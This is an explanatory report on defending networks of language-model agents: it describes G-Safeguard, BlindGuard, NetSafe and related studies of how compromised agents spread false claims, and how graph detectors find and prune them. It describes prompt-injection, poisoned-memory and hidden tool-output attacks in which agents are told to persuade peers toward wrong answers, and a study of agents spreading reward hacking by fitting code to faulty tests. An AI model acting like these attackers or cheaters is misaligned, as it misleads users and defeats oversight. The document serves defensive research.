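# Finding and cutting off compromised agents in networks of language-model agents with graph methods

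## How a group of agents becomes a graph, and what it means to cut one off

Graph-based defences for networks of language-model agents look for agents that spread false or harmful content, then remove some of the connections that carry it. An agent is a large language model with a role, and often a memory and tools such as web search, that reads and writes messages to do a task. In an agent network, several agents solve one task by sending one another messages. Developers build such networks because specialised agents that check and extend each other's work can handle tasks that a single agent handles poorly. But the same messages can carry a false claim from one agent to the next. Most research on detecting and cutting off the responsible agents dates from 2025 and 2026.

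### From a question to a vote

In the typical experiment, a handful of agents receive the same multiple-choice question. Each agent first answers alone and gives its reasons. In each of several further rounds, usually three, every agent reads the replies of the agents connected to it, then keeps or changes its answer. The network's final output is the answer that most agents give. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mentions that a further agent can instead summarise the discussion, or the last agent's answer can be used as the output.

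Majority voting gives some protection by itself. If three of eight agents argue for a wrong answer and the other five keep the right one, the group answers correctly. To gain a majority, the three must persuade two honest agents, so the attack depends on which agents receive messages from which others.

How fast a claim can travel depends on how a round is defined. In the formula of Wang and colleagues, an agent replies after the agents it listens to have replied in the same round, so a claim from the head of a chain can reach the far end within one round. In the formula in *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), an agent reads the replies of the previous round, so a claim advances one link per round. "After three rounds" can therefore mean quite different amounts of exposure. Xu and colleagues also describe networks with no common rounds, in which each agent has a queue of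 tasks and acts when the inputs for its next task are ready. Such a network has no natural moment at which every agent has just replied, which makes it harder to apply a detector that compares all the agents at once.

### Three ways to compromise an agent

A compromised agent is one whose instructions, memory or tools an attacker has altered so that it spreads false or harmful content. A misled agent is an honest one that repeats such content after receiving it from other agents. Most of the experiments use the same three kinds of compromise.

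An attacker can **alter an agent's instructions**, which the papers call prompt injection. Wang and colleagues use this attack on questions from CSQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and MMLU, a collection of exam questions from 57 subjects. The attacker gives the agent an answer, tells it the answer is certainly right, and asks it to find reasons that will persuade the other agents. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the attacker simply tells the agent to contradict the others even when they are right.

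In a **poisoned memory** attack, the attacker puts false records or passages into the material an agent consults. The usual test follows a configuration called PoisonRAG, in which the agent answers from the poisoned passages and defends its answer in discussion.

**Manipulated tool outputs** contain a hidden instruction, for instance in a web page or an email that a tool returns. The danger is that honest agents will carry it out. The test cases come from the InjecAgent dataset and don't involve answering quiz questions.

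Despite their different names, these attacks are similar in that all three tests include an agent instructed to influence its neighbours. In the prompts that Wang and colleagues print, the agent with the poisoned memory is also told to convince the others, and the agent in the tool attack is told to extract the hidden command and pass it on. An agent that merely reads a bad document and reports it in good faith is a different case, and probably harder to spot.

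### Nodes, edges and numbers

The defender represents the network as a graph in which each agent is a node and each permitted channel is a directed edge, so an edge from A to B means that A can send messages to B. The adjacency matrix, a table of zeros and ones, records which edges exist. The overall pattern of edges is called the topology. In a chain, each agent links only to the next. A tree branches from a root, and a star joins all the other agents to one hub. In a random graph, edges are placed by chance. A graph's density is the share of possible edges that are present. Wang and colleagues generate training graphs with densities from 0.2 to 1.0, where 1.0 means that every agent can send messages to every other.

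The graph shows which agents can talk to which, but not what they wrote, so the detectors add message embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning and style of a text, so that similar texts get similar numbers. The detectors generally compute embeddings with an existing model, such as Sentence-BERT, and attach each one to the agent that wrote the message. Some also attach embeddings to the edges, to include the content of each exchange as well as each agent's own replies.

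A graph neural network then updates each node's numbers by combining them with those of its neighbours. One step can be done by hand for a chain of four agents, A–B–C–D, in which neighbours write to each other. Suppose a single number sums up each agent's message. A, B and D have written similar things, so each has the number 1, while C has written something unusual and has the number 9.

| Agent | Own number | Average of neighbours | Average of the whole network |
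|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | (1 + 9) / 2 = 5 | 3 |
| C | 9 | (1 + 1) / 2 = 1 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 9 | 3 |

In one step, each agent's new value is half its own number plus half its neighbours' average. The new values are 1 for A, 3 for B, 5 for C and 5 for D. B and D changed because they are linked to C. A second step would also change A, from 1 to 2, although A and C have no direct link. With each further step, an agent receives information from one link further away.

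Simple averaging also has a weakness. In the example, it gives C and D the same value, although only C wrote anything odd and D is an honest agent whose only neighbour is C. Comparing each agent with its neighbours doesn't separate them either, since both differ from their neighbours by 8. Comparing them with the average of the whole network does, because C differs from it by 6 and D by 2. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses an agent's own value, its neighbours' average and the network's average as separate inputs, which are (9, 1, 3) for C and (1, 9, 3) for D. Other detectors rely on training to find weights that distinguish such cases. The arithmetic is similar for real embeddings, which contain hundreds of numbers, and for graphs with one-way edges, where an agent's average usually includes only the agents that write to it.

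### The detect-and-prune loop

Most of the systems share one loop, of which G-Safeguard is the first full example:

1. Collect the messages that the agents wrote in the current round.
2. Turn the messages into embeddings and place them on the graph.
3. Compute an anomaly score for each agent, a number for how far the agent departs from what the detector takes to be normal.
4. Flag the agents with high scores.
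5. Prune, that is, remove connections of the flagged agents.
6. Run the next round on the reduced graph, and start again.

Detectors differ mainly in step 3. A supervised detector learns its scoring from examples in which the compromised agents are labeled. An unsupervised detector uses no labels and learns only what ordinary conversation looks like.

Step 4 can flag every agent whose score exceeds a threshold, or it can flag a fixed number of agents. Miao and colleagues use a fixed number in their main experiments, flagging the three highest-scoring agents in networks where exactly three are compromised. This assumes that the defender knows how many agents are compromised, but a defender outside an experiment wouldn't be given that number. Miao and colleagues also test a version with a threshold, which is closer to practical use.

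The loop works on messages, so it can act only after agents have sent some. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that by the time their detector identifies an attacker, some other agents may already have accepted its claims. Pruning blocks the attacker's later messages but doesn't undo the effects of those already received.

### What pruning removes

A defender can cut off a flagged agent by removing only its outgoing edges, so that its messages no longer reach other agents, or by removing its incoming edges as well, so that it also no longer receives messages from them.

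Wang and colleagues remove only outgoing edges. Tao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) do the same in *GroupGuard*, and make the removal permanent. Miao and colleagues' formula and algorithm also remove only the edges on which a flagged agent is the sender, although they call their method "bidirectional edge pruning".

The choice makes little difference for a determined attacker, since either version silences it, but it matters more when the detector has flagged an honest agent. An honest agent that keeps its incoming edges can still read the discussion and correct a mistake, whereas one that loses all its edges has only its earlier context to work from. A flagged agent keeps its vote under either version, because the function that produces the final answer in Wang and colleagues' formulation takes in the replies of all the agents. A designer who wants to exclude flagged agents from the count has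 to do so separately.

Pruning can also harm agents that nobody has flagged. In the four-agent chain, removing C's outgoing edges leaves D with no incoming messages, and A and B lose their only route to D. If D has already adopted C's claim, the other agents can no longer persuade D to drop it. In a star, removing the hub's outgoing edges ends all discussion. In *PropGuard*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object to pruning because it blocks useful information along with harmful information.

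Pruning does even more harm when agents have different jobs. Xu and colleagues tested a network of five specialists that answers questions requiring several documents, with one agent finding the documents, another selecting evidence, and so on. With G-Safeguard's pruning, the share of runs that produced any final output, right or wrong, fell from 0.96 to 0.68. Much of the evidence for pruning comes from networks of interchangeable agents, such as eight agents debating a quiz question, which can still answer it after losing one or two. To avoid the greater harm to specialist networks, some later systems replace or repair flagged agents.

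### How to read the detection scores

Suppose a network has eight agents, three of them compromised. A detector gives the compromised agents the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and the honest agents 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5 it flags four agents:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised (3) | 2 | 1 |
| Honest (5) | 2 | 3 |

Recall is the share of compromised agents that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged agents that are compromised. The false positive rate is the share of honest agents that the detector flags. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, so it is high only if both are high.

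AUROC, which some papers write as AUC, is the chance that a random compromised agent has a higher score than a random honest one. The example has 3 × 5 = 15 pairs of one compromised and one honest agent. The compromised agent at 0.9 outscores all five honest agents, the one at 0.7 outscores four, and the one at 0.3 outscores two, so the AUROC is 11/15, or 73%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The next table compares the threshold with the rule of flagging the three highest scores.

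| Measure | Threshold of 0.5 | Three highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 2/3 = 67% | 2/3 = 67% |
| Precision | 2/4 = 50% | 2/3 = 67% |
| False positive rate | 2/5 = 40% | 1/5 = 20% |
| F1 | 57% | 67% |
| AUROC | 73% | 73% |
| Accuracy | 5/8 = 62.5% | 6/8 = 75% |

Both columns have the same scores and the same AUROC, which depends only on the ranking. Any measure that depends on which agents the detector flags can change with the rule. The fixed number has a built-in advantage because, when the defender flags exactly as many agents as are compromised, each miss comes with one false alarm, so precision equals recall.

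A detector can have a high AUROC and still prune many honest agents. Xu and colleagues tested G-Safeguard against disguised prompt injections on CSQA and measured an AUROC of 94%, a precision of 0.72 and a false positive rate of 0.20, which means that one in five honest agents was wrongly cut off. That may be tolerable in a small network. In a network of 80 agents with three attackers, the same false positive rate would mean flagging about 15 honest agents while catching two or three attackers.

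Accuracy, the share of agents that the detector classifies correctly, must be interpreted even more carefully. In the example, the threshold detector has an accuracy of 62.5%, the same as a detector that never flags any agent. Tao and colleagues report detection accuracy for networks of five agents, two of them attackers. If that figure counts individual agents, a detector that never flags any agent would have an accuracy of 60%.

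### What counts as a successful attack

Detection is only a means of stopping attacks. Most papers report the attack success rate as their main result, but they do not all define it the same way.

Wang and colleagues define attack success rate as the share of agents that give wrong or harmful replies. Tao and colleagues define it as the share of test questions on which the whole system settles on the wrong answer. Xu and colleagues define it as the probability that the attack achieves its intended outcome, and report 0.91 for an undefended network on CSQA. Rates for agents and rates for group decisions can differ widely. If three of eight agents are wrong on every question and the group decides by majority vote, the rate is 37.5% by the first definition and zero by the second. If five are wrong on every question, the rates are 62.5% and 100%.

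Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-GUARD*, avoid the confusion by reporting an attack success rate for agents and a separate defence success rate for the group's majority decision. Yan and colleagues do the same. For an undefended chain on CSQA, they report an attack success rate of 52.0% and a defence success rate of 46.7%, which means 53.3% of group decisions failed. The two failure rates are close here, as expected if the agents in most runs ended up nearly unanimous, but they may differ elsewhere.

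The rate also doesn't start at zero, because it counts every wrong answer, including mistakes honest agents make without being attacked. In Wang and colleagues' chain experiment on CSQA with GPT-4o-mini agents, 29.06% of agents were wrong in round 0, before any discussion. After three rounds under attack, 45.93% were wrong without a defence and 27.50% with G-Safeguard. The defended runs had started at 26.88%, so the share rose by less than one percentage point, and the final figure alone would overstate the attack's effect. On GSM8K, the share of wrong agents in a chain of GPT-4o agents fell from 14.16% to 10.83% with attackers present and no defence, so discussion evidently corrected more errors than the attackers caused.

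The starting value for the tool attack has a different explanation. In the chain, it is 3.07% for GPT-4o-mini and 50.00% for LLaMA-3.1-70b. Wang and colleagues built the test from cases that had not fooled GPT-4o-mini, so that model was certain to start low, but the others could start higher.

Round 0 also gives a rough estimate of noise, because the detector has not yet pruned anything and runs with and without it should agree. On CSQA they differ by up to 4.67 percentage points, so if a defence appears to improve the final rate by three or four points, the difference may be noise.

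To separate persuasion from ordinary error, Zhou and colleagues count an honest agent as infected, or misled in this report's terms, only if its first answer was right and a later one is wrong. This excludes agents that were wrong from the start, but it still includes an agent that abandons a right answer without any attacker's help. It also requires the experimenter to know the right answer.

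## How the shape of the network affects the spread of false content (NetSafe)

The number of honest agents an attacker misleads depends on which agents can read its messages and what else those agents receive. In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared undefended networks of different shapes under attack and concluded that denser networks and larger networks are more vulnerable. The evidence on size is weak. The evidence on density is fairly good, although it depends on the task and on how the agents divide the work.

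### The NetSafe experiment

NetSafe uses the usual setup, in which agents discuss a question over several turns, but runs it for longer. Six GPT-4o-mini agents answer alone in the first turn, then revise their answers in nine more. Each agent also keeps a short memory. The agents read replies from the previous turn, so a claim moves one link per turn.

One of the six agents is an attacker, whose altered instructions tell it to defend a given wrong answer as its own view. Yu and colleagues measure accuracy only for the five honest agents. The questions are 153 true-or-false statements of fact that a GPT model generated, 127 questions from CSQA and 113 mathematics problems from GSM8K.

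The five topologies are a chain, a cycle (a chain whose ends join), a binary tree, a star and a complete graph, in which every agent links to every other. The "star" has more links than a plain star. Its reported efficiency, the average over all pairs of agents of one divided by the number of links on the shortest path between them, is 0.833. That value fits a hub whose five outer agents also form a ring, whereas a plain star would have an efficiency of 0.667.

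The next table gives the honest agents' accuracy in the tenth turn, first without an attacker and then with one. The second column is the share of incoming messages that come directly from the attacker, averaged over the honest agents. Yu and colleagues don't report this share, but it can be calculated from the shapes of the graphs.

| Topology | Attacker's share of messages | Facts: none / one attacker | CSQA: none / one attacker | Maths: none / one attacker |
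|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 10% | 93.7 / 84.2 | 65.8 / 65.4 | 87.6 / 83.7 |
| Cycle | 20% | 91.8 / 78.2 | 64.3 / 61.4 | 88.8 / 83.9 |
| Binary tree | 17% | 92.6 / 75.0 | 62.9 / 57.5 | 87.6 / 83.0 |
| Star (with ring) | 33% | 92.9 / 66.8 | 66.7 / 53.5 | 89.4 / 84.8 |
| Complete | 20% | 93.5 / 80.4 | 63.8 / 58.3 | 89.4 / 85.8 |

The paper's best-known result comes from the star network on the statements of fact, where accuracy fell from 95.03% in the first turn to 66.80% in the tenth. This is a drop of 28.2 percentage points, or 29.7% in relative terms. The attacker caused nearly all of it, since the same network without an attacker ended at 92.9%.

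The attacker's share of the messages that honest agents read explains much of the ranking of the networks by lost accuracy. In the star, each honest agent has three neighbours, one of which is the attacker. In the complete graph, each has five, so four honest neighbours offset the attacker. In the chain, only one agent reads the attacker's messages directly. The tree fits less well, since it lost more accuracy than the cycle despite a slightly lower share. This is probably because its outermost agents have only one neighbour each, so they read nothing to contradict that neighbour if it accepts the false content.

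Density alone predicts the damage poorly. The chain and the tree both have five links, but on the statements of fact the attacker lowered the chain's score by 9.5 points and the tree's by 17.6. The complete graph has the most links but was not the worst on any of the three sets. Yu and colleagues also checked whether efficiency predicts the final ranking. They used a rank correlation, which is −1 if the more efficient network always does worse and +1 if it always does better. The correlation was −0.20 on the facts, −0.40 on CSQA and +0.80 on the mathematics problems.

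The complete graph does much worse against two attackers, who supply two of every five messages that an honest agent reads. Its final accuracy on the facts drops from 80.4% to 58.5%, close to the star's 57.0%, while the chain still reaches 81.4%. Dense links may therefore protect a group when there are few attackers but make it more vulnerable when there are more.

The main comparison also changes the attacker's position along with the network's shape, because the attacker sits at the end of the chain, the root of the tree and the hub of the star. Yu and colleagues tested other positions on CSQA and found small differences. In the star, final accuracy was 53.5% with the attacker at the hub and 55.5% with the attacker on the outer ring. But an attacker on the ring still has three neighbours, so the test doesn't show what would happen in a plain star, where only the hub would read that attacker's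 messages.

Small differences between these results are weak evidence. Yu and colleagues averaged three runs and report variances of about 10⁻³, which would mean a standard deviation of about three percentage points. All five results on mathematics with one attacker lie within three points of one another. The difference between the chain and the star on the facts is far larger, and it also appeared with Claude 3 Haiku agents, whose accuracy fell from 78.0% to 28.6% in the chain and from 76.2% to 9.4% in the star. Guessing would give about 50% on true-or-false statements, so most of these agents had adopted the attacker's answer.

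### Three named phenomena

Yu and colleagues use the term **agent hallucination** for the spread of one agent's false claim to the rest of the group. In one of their examples, the agents must judge whether the first law of thermodynamics says that energy cannot be created or destroyed. Two attackers argue that this is false because the statement doesn't mention that energy can change form. An honest agent first answers correctly and gives the right reason. By the fourth turn it accepts that the statement is "oversimplified" and answers "false", and in the tenth turn it defends that answer itself.

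**Aggregation safety** means that a group resists biased or harmful content because each honest agent rejects it. When one attacker defended stereotypes, GPT-4o-mini agents identified them correctly almost every time in all five topologies. But the stereotypes were crude ("All men are terrible communicators"), and with Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy fell from 96.2% to 69.3% in a chain and to 70.3% in a complete graph.

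The test with harmful content is less informative because, in the prompts that Yu and colleagues print, only the attackers receive the harmful request. The honest agent is just asked to take part in a discussion. When one honest agent faced five attackers in a complete graph, its messages had an average toxicity score of 0.097, compared with 0.920 for the attackers.

The third term, **security bottleneck**, means that adding honest agents improves safety little and may reduce it. With one attacker, the star's accuracy on the facts fell from 74.9% with seven honest agents to 71.1% with nine. But it was lower still, at 66.8%, at the end of the main experiment, which used five honest agents. In the binary tree, accuracy rose from 78.2% to 83.9% as the network grew, then slipped to 82.6%. These numbers suggest diminishing returns from extra honest agents, but they are weak evidence that larger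 networks are more vulnerable.

Later experiments also found no steady rise in the share of wrong agents as networks grew. Wang and colleagues ran undefended networks of 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80 agents. After three rounds, 26%, 27%, 23%, 51% and 23% of agents were wrong, respectively. Miao and colleagues found that 30% were wrong with 20 agents and 21% with 50. A large network is more dangerous if it contains more attackers, but that is separate from the effect of size.

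### Undefended runs in later papers

Papers that test a defence usually also report results without it, and these baselines are another check on the effect of topology. The table below shows the percentage of agents giving wrong answers on CSQA after three rounds of prompt injection.

| Source and backbone model | Chain | Tree | Star | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 | 55 | 63 | 74 | 76 |
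| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o | 34 | 34 | 41 | 44 |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | 46 | 45 | 49 | 54 |
| Wang and colleagues, LLaMA-3.1-70b | 52 | 56 | 56 | 54 |
| Wang and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 50 | 43 | 57 | 41 |
| Miao and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | 42 | 33 | 50 | 42 |

The ranking of topologies is clearest in the DeepSeek-V3 runs. About 24% of those agents were wrong before any discussion, so the attack added about 31 percentage points in the chain and over 50 in the random graph. The ranking is less consistent in the other rows. The star did worse than the chain in all six rows, although in two of them the gap is small enough to be noise. The random graph varies from worst to best between rows, which is less surprising given that "random" describes how the experimenters placed the links, not how many there are.

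The type of attack matters as well. In Miao and colleagues' runs with manipulated tool outputs, the order reverses, with attack success rates of 48% in the chain, 45% in the tree, 44% in the star and 40% in the random graph. Wang and colleagues' tool attack on GPT-4o-mini agents also did the least damage in the random graph.

The riskiest network shape also depends on the model, even among recent ones. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) measures how often agents complete harmful tasks, rather than how often they repeat a false claim. For Qwen3-VL agents, the star was the riskiest arrangement, at 37%, compared with 20–21% for a chain or a mesh. For Llama 70B, the mesh was the riskiest, at 36%. GPT-5.4 agents never exceeded 3%, so topology could make little difference.

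### Density and the fading of the detection signal

In *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026) isolated the effect of density by adding links between LLaMA-3.1-8B agents answering MMLU questions while keeping everything else the same. In their random graphs, each possible one-way link exists with probability *p*. They counted an attack as successful when the group's final decision was the wrong answer the attacker wanted. They also used AUROC to measure how well a detector's scores separated attackers from honest agents in each round. The third column below gives the first round in which the AUROC fell below a set threshold.

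| Topology | Attack success rate | Round in which the signal faded |
|---|---|---|
| Random, *p* = 0.1 | 0.16 | 3 |
| Chain | 0.18 | 3 |
| Random, *p* = 0.3 | 0.21 | 2 |
| Star | 0.22 | 2 |
| Random, *p* = 0.5 | 0.28 | 2 |
| Random, *p* = 0.7 | 0.37 | 1 |
| Random, *p* = 0.9 | 0.41 | 1 |
| Fully connected | 0.48 | 1 |

The attack success rate rises with every increase in density and is three times as high in the fully connected network as in the sparsest one. This is better evidence for the effect of density than NetSafe's comparison of named shapes, because a star and a tree differ in more than their number of links.

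Attackers become harder to identify as the agents they mislead start sending similar messages. In a fully connected network this begins at once, because every honest agent reads the attackers' first messages. A defender there has perhaps one round to act, compared with two or three in a chain. Dense networks are therefore harder to protect, because attacks spread further and the attackers become hard to identify sooner.

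The sparsest graph has a low figure, but it also keeps many agents from learning from the others. In a group of eight agents with *p* = 0.1, an agent would have 0.7 incoming links on average, and nearly half of the agents would receive no messages at all, so the others could neither mislead nor inform them.

### Why some experiments rank the shapes differently

In the experiments so far, a chain is usually one of the safer arrangements, but Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They made one agent faulty in each of six existing multi-agent systems and measured the loss in performance on code generation, mathematics, translation and text evaluation. They either rewrote the agent's profile so that it made errors that are hard to notice, or inserted errors directly into its messages.

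Linear systems, in which work passes from one agent to the next, lost 23.7 points on average. Flat systems, in which agents talk to one another as equals, lost 10.5. Hierarchical systems, in which a higher agent oversees others that also talk among themselves, lost 5.5. The order was the same for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and for both ways of introducing errors. However, only two systems represent each structure, and the systems also differ in their prompts and number of agents.

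The main difference from NetSafe is how the agents in the chain divide the work. In NetSafe, every agent answers the whole question, and a distant agent that never accepts the false claim still counts as correct. In a linear system such as MetaGPT, one agent writes the code and another tests it. If the programmer is faulty, there is no other version of the code to compare with the bad one, and no vote. Huang and colleagues attribute the strength of hierarchies to this kind of comparison, since the higher agent usually receives several answers to the same subtask.

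The division of work also helps to explain why two studies disagree about which tasks suffer most. In NetSafe, accuracy fell by an average of 18.2% on the facts, 7.4% on CSQA and only 3.2% on mathematics. An agent that can work through a problem step by step can check a neighbour's claim itself. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the more formal tasks suffered most, with code generation losing 22.6 points and mathematics 9.9, while translation lost 4.7. When the result depends on one agent's work, a single wrong line can make a whole program fail, but a slightly worse sentence barely affects a translation's quality.

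The faulty agent's position matters more when some agents have authority over others. In Camel, a system in which one agent gives instructions and the other follows them, the code generation score was 25.3 when the instructing agent was faulty and 29.3 when the other agent was. In MetaGPT, the score was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty programmer. Huang and colleagues observe that an agent whose role is to follow instructions has trouble recognising bad ones.

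Rankings also depend on how many exchanges the experiment runs. In NetSafe's star, only about half of the 28-point fall had happened by the third exchange, when many later experiments end. In its chain, the claim could not have reached the two agents farthest from the attacker by then. A short experiment can therefore make a chain look safe when the claim is still spreading slowly through it. In Wang and colleagues' chain, a claim can travel the whole length within one round, so this problem doesn't arise. The protection there more likely comes from honest agents in the middle, who can refuse to pass the claim on.

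### The same links carry corrections

Links between agents carry corrections as well as errors, so a network with no links is not necessarily the safest. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured both effects with the same method in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. Six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles answered MMLU questions in networks ranging from a chain to a fully connected network.

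For errors, Shen and colleagues took 500 questions that the group had answered correctly, made one agent give a wrong answer, and checked whether the group's final answer became wrong. For corrections, they took 500 questions that the group had got wrong, gave one agent the right answer, and checked whether the group's answer became right. The score for a network is

(1/N) × Σ (flipᵢ / √dᵢ),

where N is the number of agents, flipᵢ is 1 if changing agent i's answer reverses the outcome and 0 otherwise, and dᵢ is the number of links that agent i has. Dividing by √dᵢ gives well-connected agents less weight. A flip counts as 0.45 for an agent with five links and 0.71 for one with two, so the score understates how much more often a single agent changes the outcome in a dense network.

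The score for errors was up to 19% lower in the chain than in the fully connected network, but the score for corrections was 10.5% higher in the fully connected network. Overall accuracy was best at moderate density. Shen and colleagues conclude that the ideal network has many links around accurate agents and few around error-prone ones. To build such a network, their method, EIB-Learner, tries to predict which agents are which from the question and each agent's role. These results are also a reason why some defences reroute messages around risky agents instead of thinning the whole network.

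NetSafe's results show signs of the same trade-off. Without attackers, discussion raised accuracy on the mathematics problems by 2.5 points in the complete graph and by 0.6 in the chain. With one attacker, accuracy in the complete graph still rose from 87.1% to 89.6% by the third turn, before falling to 85.8%. Dense links also changed some of the attackers' answers. In the stereotype test, the attacker's accuracy rose from 4.7% to 22.8% in the complete graph but never exceeded 10.9% in the tree.

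Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, observed both kinds of influence in much larger networks, although the agents spread cheating rather than a false claim. Each of 12 networks had 256 agents, and each agent worked on a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code failed. An agent could pass the test only by writing code to fit it, which its instructions forbade. One planted agent cheated in every round, and every agent could see the latest code of six neighbours.

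Cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The cheat spread even though the network was very sparse, with each agent linked to six of a possible 255 neighbours. The arrangement of the links may also have mattered, since 34% of agents cheated when links were random and 26% when an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of one another. Vaid cautions that the experiment had little power to detect this difference. Copying a cheat also differs from believing a falsehood, because the cheat gave agents a way to pass a test that honest code could not pass.

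Each network also contained 64 planted honest agents. In some networks these agents only submitted correct code, and in others they also posted warnings that the test was faulty. After three rounds, 30% of agents cheated in the networks without warnings and 12% in those with warnings.

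## Training a detector on labelled attackers (G-Safeguard)

Thinning out a network's links blocks corrections as well as false claims. G-Safeguard removes only the outgoing links of agents that it classifies as compromised. The classifier is a graph neural network that Wang and colleagues trained on recorded conversations. They had planted the attackers in these conversations themselves, so they could label each agent correctly.

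### From messages to a probability

At the end of each round, the detector builds a graph from everything the agents have written so far. Each agent *i* gets a list of numbers, its node features, from the text of its current and earlier replies:

hᵢ(t) = T(Rᵢ(t), Rᵢ(1), …, Rᵢ(t−1))

Here Rᵢ(t) is agent *i*'s reply in round *t*, and T is an existing text-embedding model. Wang and colleagues mention MiniLM as an option and use Sentence-BERT in their experiments. Since older replies stay in the features, an agent that pushed a false claim in round 1 and then went quiet can still stand out in round 3.

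Each link also gets features, computed from the messages that have passed along it:

eᵢⱼ(t) = F(T(Rᵢ→ⱼ(1)), …, T(Rᵢ→ⱼ(K)))

K is the number of times agent *i* has written to agent *j*, and F is a learned function that condenses the K embeddings into one list of fixed length. F doesn't depend on the order of the messages, so the link features don't record whether a claim came early or late. In the quiz experiments, an agent writes one reply per round for all its listeners, so all its outgoing links carry the same text. Link features should be more useful when agents write different things to different recipients.

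The graph neural network then updates each agent's features in L steps, called layers:

hᵢ(t, l) = COMB( hᵢ(t, l−1), AGGR{ ψ(hⱼ(t, l−1), eⱼᵢ(t)) : agent *j* writes to agent *i* } )

The function ψ combines a neighbour's features with those of the link from that neighbour. AGGR merges the results for all the agents that write to agent *i*, and COMB merges the combined result with agent *i*'s own features. Wang and colleagues use an existing design, the edge-featured graph attention network, for ψ. "Attention" means the network learns how much weight to give each neighbour, instead of weighting them all equally as the averaging in the four-agent example did.

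Information flows only in the direction of the messages. The first agent in a one-way chain receives no messages, so the detector can judge it only by its own text.

The last step turns the final features into a probability that the agent is compromised:

pᵢ = σ( f(hᵢ(t, L)) ), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The learned function f outputs a single number, positive or negative, and σ converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. An output of 0 from f gives 50%, and an output of 2 gives 88%.

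Before the next round, G-Safeguard deletes every link that starts at a flagged agent:

E(t+1) ← E(t+1) \ { eᵢⱼ : agent *i* is flagged, agent *j* is any agent }

E(t+1) is the set of links planned for the next round, and the backslash means "without". Wang and colleagues note that a developer could instead filter what a flagged agent writes, or warn the user. The procedure relies on rounds that end at the same time for all agents, and it works less well in asynchronous networks.

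### Learning from planted attackers

Training adjusts the learned functions to minimise the cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly the probabilities fit the labels:

loss = − average of [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

The average runs over agents and rounds. The label yᵢ is 1 for a compromised agent and 0 for an honest one, so only one of the two terms counts for each agent. Confident mistakes add the most to the loss. If we treat the scores in the earlier eight-agent example as probabilities, the attacker scored 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, the attacker scored 0.3 adds 1.20, and the honest agent scored 0.8 adds 1.61. The last two account for more than half of the total of 5.03, so training would mainly raise that attacker's probability and lower that honest agent's.

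It isn't quite clear which agents should be labelled 1. In Wang and colleagues' notation, the set of attacked agents can grow from round to round as false content spreads, so it would include misled agents. But in the experiments they describe the task as recognising attackers. A detector that learned the broader definition would also silence honest agents that had believed a false claim.

Wang and colleagues produced the training data by combining quiz questions with randomly generated graphs, sampling 800 of these combinations, and recording the agents' discussions. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini in networks of eight. For the tool and memory attacks, they built similar conversations from InjecAgent and PoisonRAG.

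The experimenter picks the attackers in such an experiment, so the labels are already known. Miao and colleagues object that a defender in practice seldom has labels, because real attacks are rare and disguised. A developer could stage attacks on a copy of the network and train on those, but the detector would then learn the attacks the developer had thought of. Miao and colleagues found that G-Safeguard does much worse on a type of attack missing from its training data.

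### The test networks

Wang and colleagues tested the detector on chains, trees, stars and random graphs. They used five backbone models released in 2024: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, LLaMA-3.1-70B, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. All the training conversations came from GPT-4o-mini, so the tests on the other four models also show whether the detector works on text from a model it hasn't seen. Three question sets covered altered instructions, and tools and memory had one set each, making 100 combinations of model, topology and dataset.

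The paper doesn't give the number of attackers. It was probably three of the eight agents, as in Miao and colleagues' copy of the set-up and in *SAIGuard* (2026), which presents another defence.

The reported error rates seem to measure how many of the honest agents are wrong, leaving out the attackers. On CSQA and MMLU, an attacker defends a wrong answer from the start, so a rate that included three attackers among eight agents would be at least 37.5%. The reported rate for DeepSeek-V3 agents on MMLU in a random graph starts at 3.97%.

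### What pruning achieved

The next table shows the reported percentage of agents giving wrong or harmful replies, averaged over the five models and four topologies.

| Attack and dataset | Before discussion | After three rounds, no defence | After three rounds, G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered instructions, CSQA | 26.5 | 51.3 | 29.9 |
| Altered instructions, MMLU | 15.6 | 37.4 | 15.4 |
| Altered instructions, GSM8K | 9.9 | 10.4 | 7.3 |
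| Tool outputs, InjecAgent | 16.6 | 37.7 | 25.0 |
| Poisoned memory, PoisonRAG | 9.9 | 31.9 | 16.9 |

Against attacks that alter agents' instructions, pruning returns the network to roughly the error rate it had before the agents exchanged messages. On CSQA, the attack added about 25 percentage points to the error rate, and G-Safeguard prevented all but 3.5 of them. On MMLU, it prevented the whole increase. On the mathematics problems, the attack hardly raised the error rate, and once the attackers were cut off, discussion among the remaining agents corrected some of their initial mistakes.

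The defence was less effective against the other two attacks, preventing about 60% of the increase from manipulated tool outputs and 68% from poisoned memory.

Honest agents that discuss a question without attackers present might improve on their first answers, so an error rate near the starting level isn't necessarily the best possible result. Wang and colleagues report no runs without attackers, so their tables don't show how much of any such improvement the pruned networks kept.

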